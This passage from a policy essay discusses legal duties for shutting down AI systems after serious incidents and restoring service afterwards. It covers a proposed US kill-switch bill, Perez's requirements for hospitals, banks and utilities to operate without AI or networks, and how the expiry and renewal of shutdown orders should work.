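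Companies may also have a commercial reason to prepare. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common, with most falling well short of catastrophe. Jackson argues that firms and countries that recover well could overtake those that developed advanced AI first. If so, a tested fallback would be useful in many ordinary years, and companies wouldn't have to rely on the possibility of a national shutdown to justify its cost.

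### What the law could require

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or what evidence they need. The voluntary accord that leading American developers signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't mention stopping AI systems.

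The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, comes closer to dealing with recovery. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. But the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting.

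Perez proposes wider duties for hospitals, banks and utilities, which would have to keep essential services going while AI is unavailable, at a minimum level set by each sector's rules. A hospital would have to be able to decide which patients need treatment first, a bank to authorise payments, and a utility to supply water. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. According to Perez, existing American rules on emergency planning in health care, finance and electricity don't require organisations to be able to operate without AI.

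This would be a useful floor, but a service that can run without AI may still need a network. A hospital could satisfy the duty by replacing an AI system with staff who use an online patient database. If the authorities then cut the network to contain the AI, the hospital would lose both the AI system and the database. For the larger cuts, the test would have to be whether the hospital can provide its minimum service with its outside connections off.

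Perez would also require the authority that orders a stop to have its own fallback plan, so that it can act without the systems it may shut down. The authority would need its own contact details for operators, a way to reach them without public networks, and a way to prove that its orders are genuine. The same arrangements would let it order the restart. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery, which makes it easy for one order to damage both.

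Under one of Perez's safeguards, an emergency order would expire after a short period unless the authority renewed it on fresh evidence. This protects companies from a shutdown that continues without reason. But if the order has cut the authority's own communications, operators may never hear that it was renewed. Some would restart when it expired, possibly while the AI was still active, and others would stay off for fear of breaking the law. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, containment would stay in place until the threat was gone, so an operator that never heard the all-clear would stay off indefinitely. The original order should therefore specify what operators should do if they hear nothing, where to send someone for instructions, and who can approve a restart in person.
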